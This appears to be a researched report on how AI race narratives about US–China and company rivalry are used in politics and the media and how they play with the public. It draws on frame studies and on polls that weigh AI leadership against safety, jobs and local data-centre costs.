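# How Competition and Race Narratives About AI Affect Different Public Audiences

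## What a race narrative is and who uses it

Countries, above all the United States and China, are competing over artificial intelligence (AI), as are the companies that build the most capable systems. Politicians, executives and commentators often describe this rivalry as a race. A *race narrative* is an account of AI development as a contest between countries or companies that one side must win. Such narratives appear in government strategies, testimony to legislatures, lobbying campaigns and the news, often alongside calls for measures such as lighter regulation or more public money. It is much less clear how the public responds to these narratives than how often it hears them. Few experiments have tested race messages about AI directly, and much of what researchers know about such messages comes from work on other political subjects.

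### Three versions of the race

The race narrative that dominates American politics is about competition between countries. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration released in July 2025, opens by stating that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. China is the main rival, and one of the plan's aims is to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The rewards for winning are large and vague: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The consequences of losing are clearer in the plan's longer introduction, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, reprints in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments from its researchers. There the administration predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so the loser would presumably have to follow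 another country's standards.

In the military version, the prize is victory in war. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the country that builds new technology into its war-fighting fastest wins. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a newspaper advertisement addressed to the new president that read "America Must Win the AI War." *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article from Transformer, an outlet that covers AI, describes both the testimony and the advertisement. China is again the rival, and losing would mean subjection to it. The idea also appears outside the United States. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 statement that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

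In the third version, companies race each other. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, used it before the US Senate's Judiciary Committee, saying that testing and auditing should happen at regular checkpoints as "companies race to be the first". The rivals are other developers, who Amodei said "are not likely to slow down anytime soon". Each company aims to be first, and those that lose leave the market to a competitor. The testimony is in a collection of speech about AI that Stone analysed at the University of Cambridge for *International AI Narratives Research* (2024).

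Speakers move freely between these versions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that the race story has taken hold in the United States. The recommendation treats AI development as a race between countries and takes a wartime program as its model, but private companies would probably do much of the work.

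### Frames, treatment effects and moderators

A race narrative is a *frame*, a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others. Sociologists use the word more broadly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) defines frames as the schemas through which people make sense of the world and take action. The study combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identified three debates in which people push competing frames. One is about the morality of how people use AI, particularly whether to slow down or speed up its development. The race narrative mostly supports speeding up, but Amodei used the race between companies to argue for checkpoints.

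The word "framing" has two meanings. It can mean rewording the same fact, as when a surgeon tells patients either that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. If patients then choose differently, the wording alone caused the difference. Framing can also mean choosing which consideration to stress. One senator discussing an AI safety bill might talk about China's plans, while another talks about accidents. Both may be telling the truth, but their listeners receive different information.

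Race narratives nearly always work by stressing a particular consideration, which affects how experiments on them should be interpreted. Someone who changes their mind after hearing a race message may have been swayed by the race metaphor, or may have learned a fact, such as that China's government set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030. Comparing people who saw the message with people who saw nothing can't separate these two effects.

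The metaphor used to describe a problem may affect which policies people prefer. Stone recounts an experiment at Stanford in which 500 people read news reports about local crime, all with the same statistics. People whose reports described criminals as beasts on the prowl tended to want more police and prisons, while those whose reports described crime as a contagious virus were more likely to want education and social reform. The experiment only covered crime reporting, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to AI.

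Experiments like this one measure a *treatment effect*, which is the difference in average answers between people randomly shown a message and people not shown it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of 1,000 people read a paragraph about the race with China, and then everyone says whether the government should speed up AI development. If 40% say yes without the paragraph and 46% say yes with it, the treatment effect is 6 percentage points. This result is credible because the coin toss leaves the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the paragraph.

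Now suppose that half the people in each group support party A and half support party B:

| (invented figures) | Without the message | With the message | Treatment effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party A | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| Party B | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Everyone | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

Party is a *moderator* here, a trait of the audience that changes the size or direction of a treatment effect. The 20-point gap between the parties in the first column shows only that they disagreed before anyone read the message, which an ordinary poll would also have found. The average can also hide opposite effects in the two parties. If party B had dropped to 24% after reading the message, the overall effect would still be +3 points, and a campaign that looked only at the total would have recorded a small success even though support had fallen in half its audience.

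### Who tells the story

The largest count of race language is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 325 news sources, covering 2012 to 2020, found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and used keywords to look for four frames in them. It identified the Competition frame, which describes AI development as a race between two or more actors, by mentions of AI within 20 characters of a term such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry". The other frames were World Without Work (AI replaces human labour), Economic Gold Rush (AI creates enormous wealth) and Killer Robots (weapons that choose their own targets).

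| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Uses, 2012–2020, without press-release services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1,193 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 610 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 369 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 444 |

Competition led clearly, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three frames together. The last column excludes PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute announcements for companies and other organisations. These three services supplied 43% of all the AI articles and 30% of the uses of the Competition frame, so a fair part of what the study counts as news is publicity. Without them, Competition's lead over Economic Gold Rush is smaller in absolute terms, but Competition still has nearly twice as many uses as the next most common frame.

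However, only 2.6% of all the AI articles used any of the four frames. Competition accounted for 1.3% of AI articles in 2020, down from a peak in 2015. The keyword search also missed some articles. When the team checked a sample of 250 by hand, they found six that the keywords should have caught. If the same rate held across the roughly 122,000 articles without a detected frame, the search missed about 2,900, nearly as many as it found. The database also lacked several major outlets, including The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post.

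Imbrie and colleagues suggest that the harsher tone the foreign-policy press adopted between 2012 and 2015 may have spread to outlets with general audiences. The timing fits, but their figures by outlet are mixed. The New York Times used the Killer Robots frame (121 times) more than the Competition frame (105), while CNN used Competition about twice as often as any other frame.

In these articles, AI companies made up 36% of the organisations mentioned alongside the Competition frame, US government bodies 17% and foreign governments barely 1%. Google was the most mentioned organisation and Donald Trump the most mentioned person. The count therefore mixes races between countries with races between firms, and a "battle for talent" in Silicon Valley counts as much as an arms race with China.

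It also mixes believers with critics. An earlier CSET study, *Mainframes* (2020), sorted uses of the Competition frame by purpose in some 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world. A growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the frame itself. In the United States, the people most often associated with calls for change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

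Stone's study is much smaller and looks at speech more closely. It covers 300,000 words from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Much of it comes from committee hearings, and social media comments on those proceedings represent the public. Stone sorted the language into 22 families of metaphor. Industry speakers were unusually consistent in using one family, which Stone calls Journey-Race. Civil servants talked of journeys without a rival or a clear destination ("we're on the path"). Advocates and academics used many metaphors, including war, ecosystems and buildings, and often combined several in one passage.

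Stone reads the race metaphor as assuming that the prize is good, that the race has already begun, and that the public's part is to cheer for its champion. It also assumes that rules exist to keep the race fair, so the question of whether to race at all never comes up. Stone takes the consistent language of industry speakers as a sign of deliberate choice. That may be right, but companies that share an interest and face the same committees might converge on the same language without planning to. Stone reports which frames each group favours but not how often they use them, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

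*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 in which industry witnesses linked unhindered AI development to American values, and a number of senators then made the same link. Companies used similar language when the government asked for comments on its forthcoming Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, from data centres to copyright.

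Companies use the race narrative to argue for different policies. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, arguing that China must not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called such controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, as Trump's White House adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. They disagree because they have different prizes in mind. Withholding chips from China makes sense if the prize is AGI and a lasting lead, but not if it is market share, which grows with sales.

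In September 2026, President Trump used the race narrative to answer a proposal from within the AI industry to slow development. On 12 September, Amodei said that developers should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump replied the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". He acknowledged that some guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Within days, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) noted that Chinese state media were calling the same proposal an American strategy of containment. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump ruled out both slowing down and cooperating with China.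 *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Wang argued in 2025 that America must hurry because it risked falling behind, and Trump argued in 2026 that it must not slow down because it was far ahead. News about who is leading will probably do little to settle the debate over how fast America should move if people can cite either a lead or a lag to support the same policy.

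### Is there really a race?

The argument for calling AI competition a race starts with what governments do. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes China as the principal competitor of the United States in AI, with state-backed industrial policy, strong technology firms, a large scientific workforce and a vast home market. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, which is how states treat rivals. When the Action Plan appeared, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

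The stakes may be real too. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they take seriously the possibility that AGI could soon lead to far more capable systems and give one country a decisive advantage. Sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant inventions must still be procured and produced, or that espionage and countermeasures would erode the advantage.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early and influential case against race narratives in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They grant that the rhetoric reflects real changes, such as firms competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals, but they argue that the narrative and an actual race each create risks. In a race, competitors have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and the chance of conflict rises. The narrative alone can cause some of this, since a government that believes its rival is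 racing has a reason to race too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore look for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

Later critics have extended the argument. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, points out that supply chains, researchers and open-source software still cross borders. Xiao also notes that rivalry leads each government to read the other's precautions as hostile. Other critics trace the AI race narrative to older racial fears about China.

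The narrative also faces a factual objection, which Ó hÉigeartaigh has since put more bluntly: a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the stronger forms of the narrative come almost entirely from the West (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). On this view, the actual race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Transformer's reporting supports part of this. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" towards AGI. Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power into one national effort, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human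 ability.

Some people who use the race narrative stand to profit from it. Transformer reports that in 2017 Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." An interest in a claim does not make it false, and Transformer accepts that some who tell the story sincerely believe it. There are also fewer independent critics than the number of publications suggests, since the Transformer article draws on research its reporter did with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

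The two camps are partly arguing about different races. There is strong evidence of a contest over markets, chips and military uses of AI, but so far only weak evidence that China's government is rushing to build AGI. People use "race" for both, so a listener can't easily tell which one the speaker has evidence for.

The texts also don't show how listeners interpret the race narrative. Imbrie and colleagues call frames a "barometer of public perceptions", but their tally includes no data on readers, so a press release that nobody opened counts as much as a front-page story. Stone argues that advocates' talk of war leads the public to look for an enemy, settle on China, and then side with the companies as its champions. Each step is plausible, but Stone inferred them from the structure of the speeches and from online comments, and people who comment on committee hearings aren't typical of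 the public. Even a complete record of their comments wouldn't show what they thought before they heard the speeches.

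## Opinion polls on whether leading in AI matters

Most Americans tell pollsters that it matters whether their country leads the world in AI. How much it seems to matter depends on how the pollster asks, especially on whether the question covers AI leadership alone or alongside other goals. None of the polls below tested the effect of a race message, so they show who already agrees with the race description but not how hearing it affects people.

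### Questions about leadership alone

The highest figures come from RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). RAND, an American research institute, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people in spring 2025. It asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Of those surveyed, 72% chose 6 or higher, including 37% who chose 10, while 13% chose the midpoint and 6% chose 0. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader, with 72% choosing 6 or higher and 38% choosing 10.

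RAND concluded that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race "should be a top national priority". This goes beyond the data, because neither question asked people to compare leadership with other priorities. People can also want their country to lead without thinking of AI as a race that only one side can win.

RAND found that, among people of the same sex, age and education, those who said they were more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and self-driving cars rated US leadership as more important. They were not significantly more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the two sets of answers, though they look alike, have different sources. It suggests that many people want the United States to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, while their worry about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry and has little to do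 with AI in particular.

The inference about China is reasonable, because if people feared Chinese leadership for what AI can do, knowing more about AI would probably change how afraid they were. The inference about opportunity is weaker, because familiarity with AI could reflect other differences between people. Those who follow AI closely also hear more talk of a race, and some of them work in technology and would benefit if American companies did well. RAND adjusted for sex, age and education, but not for party or occupation.

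RAND also points out that Americans readily use Chinese technology. In January 2025 the chat app from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, and a third of American adults say they use TikTok. The people who downloaded these apps may not be the ones who worry about China, but that worry clearly hasn't stopped many Americans from using Chinese apps.

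About a year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported a figure that looks much lower. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives the full breakdown: 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all.

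Pew's headline figure of 43% leaves out people who answered "somewhat important". Including them brings the total to 77%, slightly above the 72% RAND found a year earlier, so the gap between the headline figures is not evidence that support fell. Nobody knows exactly where "somewhat important" would fall on RAND's scale, but 6 or 7 is a fair guess. The results could truthfully support both a campaigner's claim that three quarters of Americans think AI leadership is important and an opponent's claim that fewer than half think it is very important.

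### Who agrees

Pew's breakdown by group is the most detailed:

| How important is it for the US to lead in AI? (Pew, June 2026) | Extremely or very | Somewhat | Not too or not at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 43% | 34% | 22% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 35% | 29% |
| Men | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Women | 36% | 36% | 25% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
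| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| No bachelor's degree | 39% | 35% | 24% |

The gap between the parties is 20 points, and the gap between the oldest and youngest adults is 30. These gaps may partly overlap, since older Americans are more likely to be Republicans. RAND found the same pattern for sex, age and education. Men rated US leadership as more important than women did, ratings tended to rise with age, and people with no more than a high school diploma gave lower ratings. RAND's report does not break down results by party.

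People disagree mostly about how much leading in AI matters, rather than whether it does. In Pew's survey, 69% of Democrats and 63% of people under 30 said that leading was at least somewhat important. People under 30 were the only group in which more said it was unimportant than said it was extremely or very important.

The same groups divide in the same way over American power in general. In a poll reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, most Republicans thought their lives would get worse if China surpassed the United States in power and influence, while most Democrats thought theirs would not. Younger generations were also more ambivalent than older ones about the value of American power. The gaps Pew found may therefore have more to do with feelings about the country's place in the world than with views of AI.

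A single poll can't show whether President Trump's talk of an AI race caused the party gap. Republicans may have learned from Trump that leading matters, or they may have believed it already and Trump may have chosen language that appealed to them. Pew notes that Joe Biden also stressed keeping AI technology away from adversaries like China, so Democrats had heard part of the argument from their own side. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group that had not heard the race narrative, and by 2026 few such people were probably left.

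Pew also asked which country is ahead, and 36% chose China, while only 12% chose the United States. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Pew Research Center (2026) varied which country was listed first, so the order of the answers does not explain China's lead in the poll. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to put the United States ahead (17% to 9%), but Republicans still named China more often (30%).

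In June, few Americans thought the United States was ahead, as Trump later assumed. Their views were closer to Alexandr Wang's, that it risked falling behind. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), and women more likely than men (41% to 31%), yet Democrats and women cared less about leading. These comparisons are between groups, so individuals who think China is ahead may still care more about leading. But they suggest that telling people China is winning may not be enough to make them want to race.

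### Whether people expect AI to help

People can want the United States to lead in AI without expecting AI to strengthen the country. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll that asked 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 whether AI helps or hurts in six areas. US competitiveness with other countries was the only area where more people said AI helps (38%) than hurts (32%), while 29% saw no difference. In a sample of this size, a six-point lead is only just distinguishable from chance. Responses were much more negative on privacy, where 63% said AI hurts and 13% said it helps, and on job creation, where 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps.

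Democrats and independents were each at least ten points more likely to say that AI hurts American competitiveness than that it helps, so the overall lead for "helps" must have come from Republicans. Voters under 30 were also more likely to say it hurts, while voters aged 65 and over were not. The groups that doubt AI helps competitiveness are the same ones that care less about leading in AI in Pew's survey.

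Another survey appears to contradict the Fox result. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adults what impact AI would have on various areas over the next ten years. For "U.S. competition with China," 5% expected a positive impact and 43% a negative one, according to the August edition of the center's topline report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), uses the same label. Read literally, this means that more Americans expect AI to hurt than help their country in its competition with China.

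That reading is probably wrong. The figures come from the spring interviews, and the May edition, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), words the item as "Relations between the United States and China". The spring press release, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), also describes the question as being about relations and refers readers to the May document for the exact wording. The August edition shortened the names of several other items too, changing "Movies, music, and other creative arts" to "The creative arts", for example, but the shortened label for the China item changed its meaning.

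The surveys are consistent if respondents were judging relations between the two countries, because people can expect AI both to make the United States more competitive and to worsen its relations with China. Pessimism about relations crosses party lines, with 48% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans in the May edition expecting a negative impact, though 30% of all respondents were unsure. This pessimism is hard to use as evidence for or against the race narrative, because people who think America must win and people who think the race is a dangerous mistake would both expect relations to suffer.

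### The same goal in a list

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults how important each of several possible aims, including competition with China, should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the poll, conducted on 24–28 September 2026.

About eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story. Most also gave high importance to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which ranked lowest among the aims the story lists.

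Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on how important human control, workers and innovation were. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high importance to economic growth and to competing with other countries like China, while Democrats were more likely to give high importance to the environment. AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of error of 4.7 points for Republicans and 4.3 for Democrats, so a difference between the parties of less than about six points could be due to chance.

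AP-NORC's "slightly fewer" than half is close to the 43% in Pew's poll, which asked about leadership alone. Both figures count people who answered "extremely" or "very" important, though Pew asked about leading the world and AP-NORC about the government's aims. AP-NORC's respondents valued other aims on the list more than competition, but there is little sign that placing competition in a list made people value it less.

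Someone who rates human control of AI at 10 out of 10, protecting workers at 9 and US leadership at 8 would count among the 72% who think leadership is important in a survey like RAND's, but would put leadership last if asked to rank the three. If everyone answered this way, one pollster could accurately report unanimous support for leading in AI, and another could accurately report that it was the public's lowest priority of the three.

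Asking about AI leadership on its own may also lead more people to call it important, because they don't have to weigh it against other goals. Some may also feel disloyal saying that their own country's leadership doesn't matter. Neither RAND nor Pew tested for this effect, which would require asking a random half of the sample about leadership alone and the other half about it in a list of goals.

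Results from lists depend on which items the pollster includes, which is a weakness of the format. Almost nobody objects to human control or to protecting workers, so support for most other goals would look modest in comparison. Competitiveness ranked first in the Fox poll partly because the alternatives were areas such as privacy and jobs, where people think AI does harm.

Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* shows that asking about a list of issues can also produce a headline that supports the race narrative. In the summer of 2025, the polling company asked 1,509 adults how concerned they were about various issues, including "Foreign nations winning the AI race". The majority in the headline includes the 27% who were only somewhat concerned. Another 16% were very concerned and 16% extremely concerned, while 30% were not at all concerned and 11% said they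 were unfamiliar with the topic. The 38% who chose the maximum level of concern in RAND's survey looks far higher, but RAND's question named China rather than "foreign nations".

The choice of items matters most when the sponsor has a stake in the result. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), a Semafor news report, describes a March 2026 poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign commissioned the poll. This coalition of creative organisations includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens and who would benefit from stronger copyright. An earlier poll for the campaign, covered in Mediaite's *Poll*, found that 87% of Trump voters wanted AI companies to get permission before training for-profit models on the work of writers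 and artists.

The sponsor had a stake in the results, which is a reason to look for other evidence. AP-NORC, which had no such stake, also found that competition with China came behind protections for the public. The claim about copyright has less support because AP-NORC's published results don't cover it. The campaign's comparison is also uneven because it sets support for policies against agreement with a broad goal. It also concerns leadership in technology generally rather than in AI.

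Trump used the race narrative to reject Amodei's proposed slowdown less than two weeks before the AP-NORC poll began, and again ruled out a slowdown while the poll was under way. Some respondents had evidently heard the argument and rejected it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she didn't accept the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". The low ranking of competition doesn't prove that Trump's message failed, because competition might have ranked even lower without it.

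AP-NORC's list also let people rate every aim as highly important. To find out how much they would give up to win, a pollster has to ask whether they would accept a specific sacrifice.

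## Poll questions that set the race against safety, jobs and local costs

Several pollsters have asked Americans *forced-choice questions*, which make them pick between two stated priorities, such as strict safety rules and a lead over China in AI. In most of these polls, more people choose safety, jobs or the local electricity supply than choose the race. The margin ranges from almost nothing to about 70 points, and much of that variation probably comes from how the pollsters worded the options.

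### Two early polls from opposite camps

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that wants AI development to be more cautious, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who cared only about defeating China had a good reason to pick it. Choosing it didn't require anyone to accept falling behind, although TIME presented the result as scepticism about racing China.

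Another question in the same poll has a similar problem. Half of voters wanted the United States to use its AI advantage to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option assumes that America is ahead and can make other countries stop, so voters who chose it did not have to choose between safety and supremacy.

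America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project associated with former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, worried that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights would inspire laws that let China take the lead. At first, 66% of its respondents preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits was almost equal among Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%). The project then asked respondents to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI and repeated the question. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose to 33%, and support for limits fell to 50%.

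Of the polls here, this one comes closest to testing a race narrative, because the same people answered before and after thinking about China. The 14-point rise is large, but the project had no comparison group that answered twice without the reminder, and people who hear a question again may guess that the pollster hopes for a different answer. Limits still led by 17 points, even though the poll's sponsor was arguing against them.

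### Safety rules and slower development

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, an American polling company, on 3–7 April 2026. The company asked a harder question than the AI Policy Institute did, and a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but even with that trade-off, more Republicans wanted it than opposed it.

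Swartz calls this a consistent pattern because a Change Research survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025 gave similar results. But the questions differed. According to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, 62% chose strict rules to make AI safe and fair, "even if it slows innovation", while 20% chose fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk. Slower innovation is a milder downside than losing to China, which may be why Republican support for rules sounds weaker in the 2026 survey. Swartz reports only that Republican supporters outnumbered opponents in 2026, whereas a majority of Republicans chose strict rules in 2025.

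In the same 2025 survey, 65% of voters said trying to keep America's lead over China was worthwhile, including 53% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 80% of Republicans. This 65% and the 62% who wanted strict rules add up to 127%, so at least 27% of voters must have held both views.

The overlap is larger in a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that works on America's technological rivalry with China. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% put speed first. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults held both views. The wording probably raised support for rules. People had to choose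 between "maintaining" rules and reducing them, which makes regulation sound as if it is already in place, and the only drawback the question gave was slower development.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 80% of registered voters favoured careful AI development to manage potential risks, and about 20% favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A comparable Fox News question in May 2026 didn't mention China, and 80% of voters put protecting the public first while 19% put promoting innovation first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

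Naming China seems to have made no difference to the totals, but the age pattern reversed. When the reason given for speed was China, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to want caution. When the reason was innovation, 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of the oldest group. The questions differed in other ways too, so the mention of China may not fully explain the reversal. But older Americans care much more than younger ones about leading in AI, and mentioning China could well lead more of them to choose speed without changing the overall figure much.

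A Politico poll published on 16 September 2026 had a much closer result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but the public split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritise keeping the lead.

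This differs sharply from the AI Policy Institute's earlier polling, in which 82% wanted to slow down because of the risk of an accidental catastrophe and 8% wanted to speed up. The possibility of falling behind probably explains much of the difference, though the polls were at least two years apart. It is harder to explain why Change Research found a majority for caution when its question also mentioned losing the lead. One possibility is that "stricter rules" can mean inspections or safety tests, which many people might expect to require little sacrifice, whereas slowing down directly sacrifices speed. The news had also changed by the time Politico published its results, four days after Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown and after Trump had rejected it.

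### Jobs and company profits

Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, set the race against jobs in a poll of 6,594 people on 11 March 2026. It asked which of two goals the government should prioritize as AI grows. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, by funding new jobs and basic benefits such as health care, even if that limited American technology companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives to keep innovating "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profited while eliminating American jobs. The wording appears in the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*.

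Respondents chose helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. People who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose it by 67% to 15%, swing voters by 56% to 23% and Trump voters by 50% to 24%.

The trade-offs in the two options are far from equal. Under the first, a technology company pays for the help to workers, while under the second, winning means losing jobs that the respondent or a neighbour might hold. The first option also includes no warning that America would fall behind. The result shows that people would rather protect workers than enrich companies, but not that they would protect workers if it meant losing to China.

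ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* goes further and dismisses the question as a false choice. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation, objects that the wording presupposes a conflict between workers and technology companies, and argues that new technology generally raises living standards. ITIF is right that the wording creates the conflict, since a government could fund jobs for displaced workers and encourage companies to innovate at the same time. The question is lopsided, but ITIF makes it look more so by leaving out the second option's words about outcompeting the rest of the world, which are the main reason to choose that option.

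ITIF also complains that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of an economy "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views. The survey dates are evidence against this, because Blue Rose asked in December 2025 whether the country was rigged and asked about AI priorities three months later. ITIF's other example, a line about technology that will "further stack the deck", comes from the firm's commentary for readers.

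ITIF is right that Blue Rose has a partisan purpose, since the final slide of its report is about which videos increase support for Democrats. That is a good reason to read the wording closely, but ITIF is wrong to conclude that we can learn "nothing" from the answers about what people want. Another question in the same survey didn't mention the race. In response, 55% said that technology companies shouldn't make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% said they should profit as much as the market allows. Trump voters split 46% to 30%. The companies' side did slightly better on this question than when Blue Rose offered victory over the rest of the world as a reason to support them. This isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that mentioning the race made people more willing to accept job losses.

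### Electricity and water

The AI race requires data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and people may notice the cost on their electricity bills. *Data center opposition more important than competition with China*, from the conservative-leaning news service The Center Square, covers a poll of 2,585 registered voters on 1–4 June 2026. In the poll, 54% thought more data centres were not worth the potential strain on local electricity, water and infrastructure, while 29% thought they were important for national security and competing with China. Harris voters were against them by 63% to 19%, but Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 41%.

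Mike Noble, whose firm Noble Predictive Insights ran the poll, said that the argument about China had failed to persuade people and blamed poor messaging. But everyone who took the poll saw China listed among the reasons for building, and support might have been lower if the poll had left China out.

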